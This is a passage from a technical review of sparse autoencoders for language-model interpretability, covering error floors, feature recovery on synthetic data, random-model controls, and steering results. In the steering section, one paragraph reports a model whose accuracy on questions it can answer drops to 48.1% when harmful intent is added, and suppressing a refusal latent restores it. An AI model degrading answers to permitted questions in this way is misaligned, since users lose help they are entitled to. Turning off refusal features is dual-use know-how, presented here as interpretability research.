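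Lost information alone cannot explain a 7.5-fold increase in cross-entropy. From a typical starting value of 2 or more, cross-entropy would rise to at least 15, whereas a model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 the same probability would have a cross-entropy of about 12.5. Removing the dense part must push the activation into a state that the later layers handle badly, as removing massive activations does. A classification test is better evidence that the dense part carries content. Removing the dense part reduced accuracy in identifying the topic of exam questions from 98.7% to chance, whereas removing 2,048 topic-related latents made almost no difference.

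### The error that SAEs leave behind

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error, x − x̂, is much more systematic than random noise. If activations were sums of a few features plus random noise, a good enough dictionary would leave only the noise in the error.

For published SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on about 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the map explained an average of 15% to 72% of the variance in the error's coordinates. A separate linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly also tended to have high error in larger ones.

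A missing latent is one source of predictable error. If no combination of latents covers a unit vector u, the error contains (u · x)u, which is a linear function of the activation x. A wider dictionary can fix this by adding the missing direction. If the encoder instead switches the wrong latents on or off, the resulting error depends on thresholds, so a linear map can't fully predict it.

Widening the dictionary helps, but with diminishing returns. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

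$$0.186 + 2.708\,D^{-0.317},$$

where D is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and never falls below 18.6%. In the middle layers they studied, the part of the error that a linear map can't predict stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, so the improvement came from the predictable part.

The 18.6% floor is an extrapolation for one sparsity level and one SAE training method, not a proven limit. A slower search for the best latents in the same dictionary barely reduced the unpredictable part of the error, so the encoder's imperfect choice of latents is unlikely to be the main cause. Predicting part of the error from SAEs on earlier layers reduced it more.

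The error floor may come from a faint component of the activations that has no sparse structure. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Gao and colleagues in which SAE error fell roughly as D^(−0.26) for GPT-2 activations but only as D^(−0.04) for Gaussian noise of the same dimension, where D is the dictionary width. At those rates, making the dictionary 64 times wider would cut the error by about 66% for the activations and 15% for the noise. Even a modest amount of noise-like content could therefore account for most of the error in a very wide SAE.

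The leftover error also affects the model's behaviour. When Engels and colleagues put SAE reconstructions into the model, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error each raised the loss in proportion to their size. In circuit studies, researchers usually add the error back as an unexplained term, and Shi and colleagues report that leaving it out of the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

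### Do features outnumber the dimensions?

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so its size can't show whether activations really have a sparse description. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data contained only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined penalty for error and activity than the best dictionary of two latents. Training can therefore reward latents that don't correspond to separate features.

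Evidence from toy models and from how loss changes with width supports superposition, although nobody has directly counted a language model's features. A sparse description also doesn't depend on superposition. If a model had only 3,000 features and used 50 at a time, a sparse code would still be the natural way to describe its activations, but the dictionary could be much smaller.

### Does a trained dictionary recover the features?

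Artificial data allow a direct test, because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

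An SAE can reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the features. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

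The test may be harsher than conditions in a large model. Typical interference is √(20/100), or 0.45, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, but 0.125 with 64 features active in 4,096 dimensions. Still, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the directions could be learned.

#### SAEs on untrained transformers

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested one such score on models that had learned nothing in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. The score measured how well automatic descriptions of the latents predicted which highlighted tokens really activated them.

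In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. The score fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random embedding. With fixed embeddings, a random transformer's activations still contain information about the input word, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent, using the entropy of its activity over the vocabulary. This entropy rose with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random copies. The SAE latents therefore differed between the two kinds of model in a way that the usual score did not reflect.

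Tasks with a known answer separate trained models from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues summarise work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess models, in which SAE latents reconstructed the board position with a score of 0.85 in a trained model and 0.01 in a random one. In a stricter test of whether single latents matched properties of the board, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98 on both tests, so the SAEs had recovered much of the board information in the model's activations, but far from all of it.

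#### SAEs with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. Their SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents. In the constrained version, each dictionary direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, while the encoder trained freely.

| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
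|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test edits the latents for a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as its language. On all four tests, directions that stayed near a random starting point did almost as well as fully trained ones.

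However, the constraint left the SAEs plenty of room to learn. A unit vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A latent could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its starting direction, whereas two unrelated directions at this width typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

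Freezing the directions completely, a stricter control, made a larger difference. The variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But with 225 active latents per token, single latents detected concepts as well as in the fully trained version, scoring 0.70. With so many latents and a trained encoder, some latent will match almost any common concept.

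SAEs with learned directions do better on other tests. When probes could use five latents instead of one, the baselines scored 3% to 8% lower than trained SAEs. Shi and colleagues also cite a GPT-2 task where the goal was to reproduce the effect of changing the names in a sentence by editing a few latents. An SAE with frozen random directions did much worse on this task than trained SAEs. They add that trained and constrained SAEs both scored near 0.5 on the fact-changing test at the two other layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, so that test was informative at only one layer.

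#### Differences between training runs

If an SAE recovered a model's own features, two training runs with different random seeds should find the same ones. The comparison of SAE variants on Pythia 160M showed only partial agreement, and allowing more active latents can reduce agreement further. In GPT-2 Small, *Beyond SAEs* found that raising L0 from 32 to 64 increased the variance explained by BatchTopK SAEs from 91% to 93%, while the similarity between dictionaries fell from 0.82 to 0.78.

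The latents that change between training runs seem to matter less than those that recur. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they occupied subspaces that recurred across runs. An SAE can describe the same plane with many different pairs of directions, so the plane may reflect the model's structure even when the individual latents don't.

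These controls show that good reconstruction and convincing descriptions are not enough to conclude that an SAE has recovered the model's features. They also make it unsafe to treat any single latent as a unit of the model's computation without further tests. They don't show that the model lacks sparse features, because a score that hardly depends on the learned directions isn't evidence for or against such features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method itself.

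### Detection and steering

Defenders of SAEs can also point to results that don't depend on having found the true features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues with a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A person examined the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier in Pythia 70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to professions. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%.

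Single latents can have large effects too. According to the same survey, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions that it normally answered correctly. Adding a harmful intention to the prompts lowered accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing one latent associated with refusal restored it to 93%. Anthropic's report includes no broad check of what else the suppression changed.

Simpler methods usually do better than SAEs on concepts chosen in advance. Wu and colleagues scored steering methods from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept presence, fluency and instruction following. Prompting scored 0.894, steering along the difference between two average activations scored 0.239, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.165. Later, choosing the latents with labelled examples brought SAEs close to a fine-tuning baseline, though still below prompting, so part of the poor result came from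 picking the wrong latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents were worse on average at detecting concepts than ordinary logistic regression, even when training data were scarce or the labels unreliable.

Unlike a probe, an SAE can help researchers find candidate concepts that nobody thought to label. A candidate is useful if it leads to a detector or an intervention that works on new text. This standard is much easier to meet than recovering the model's own features, so meeting it is only weak evidence that the SAE has recovered them.

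### A sparse part and a dense part

The evidence now favours a mixed description, in which an activation is the sum of sparse features and a dense part that a sparse code represents badly. The dense latents and the 24-dimensional path support this description. So does *ReSAE* (2026), which removes a linearly predictable part of the activations before training SAEs on the rest. In Pythia 1.4B, this made the dictionary directions less redundant. It also lowered the variance explained, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better than those of ordinary SAEs when they replaced the activations at several layers at once.

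But "dense part" can mean two things. Deng and colleagues isolated a dense part that is strong and confined to a few directions, so a small linear path can absorb it. Engels and colleagues propose that the leftover error comes from a dense part spread over many dimensions, most of which a path with 24 numbers would miss. A linear path also can't directly supply the part of the error that a linear map fails to predict, though it could help indirectly by freeing latents for other uses.

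The evidence for the strong dense part is better than for the faint, spread-out part, although the test of the 24-dimensional path covered only one layer of one two-billion-parameter model. The boundary of the strong dense part is also partly arbitrary, because a sparse feature could share some of the same 24 directions. A useful test for the faint part would be to add dense paths of increasing size to SAEs of increasing width and see whether the error still levels off.
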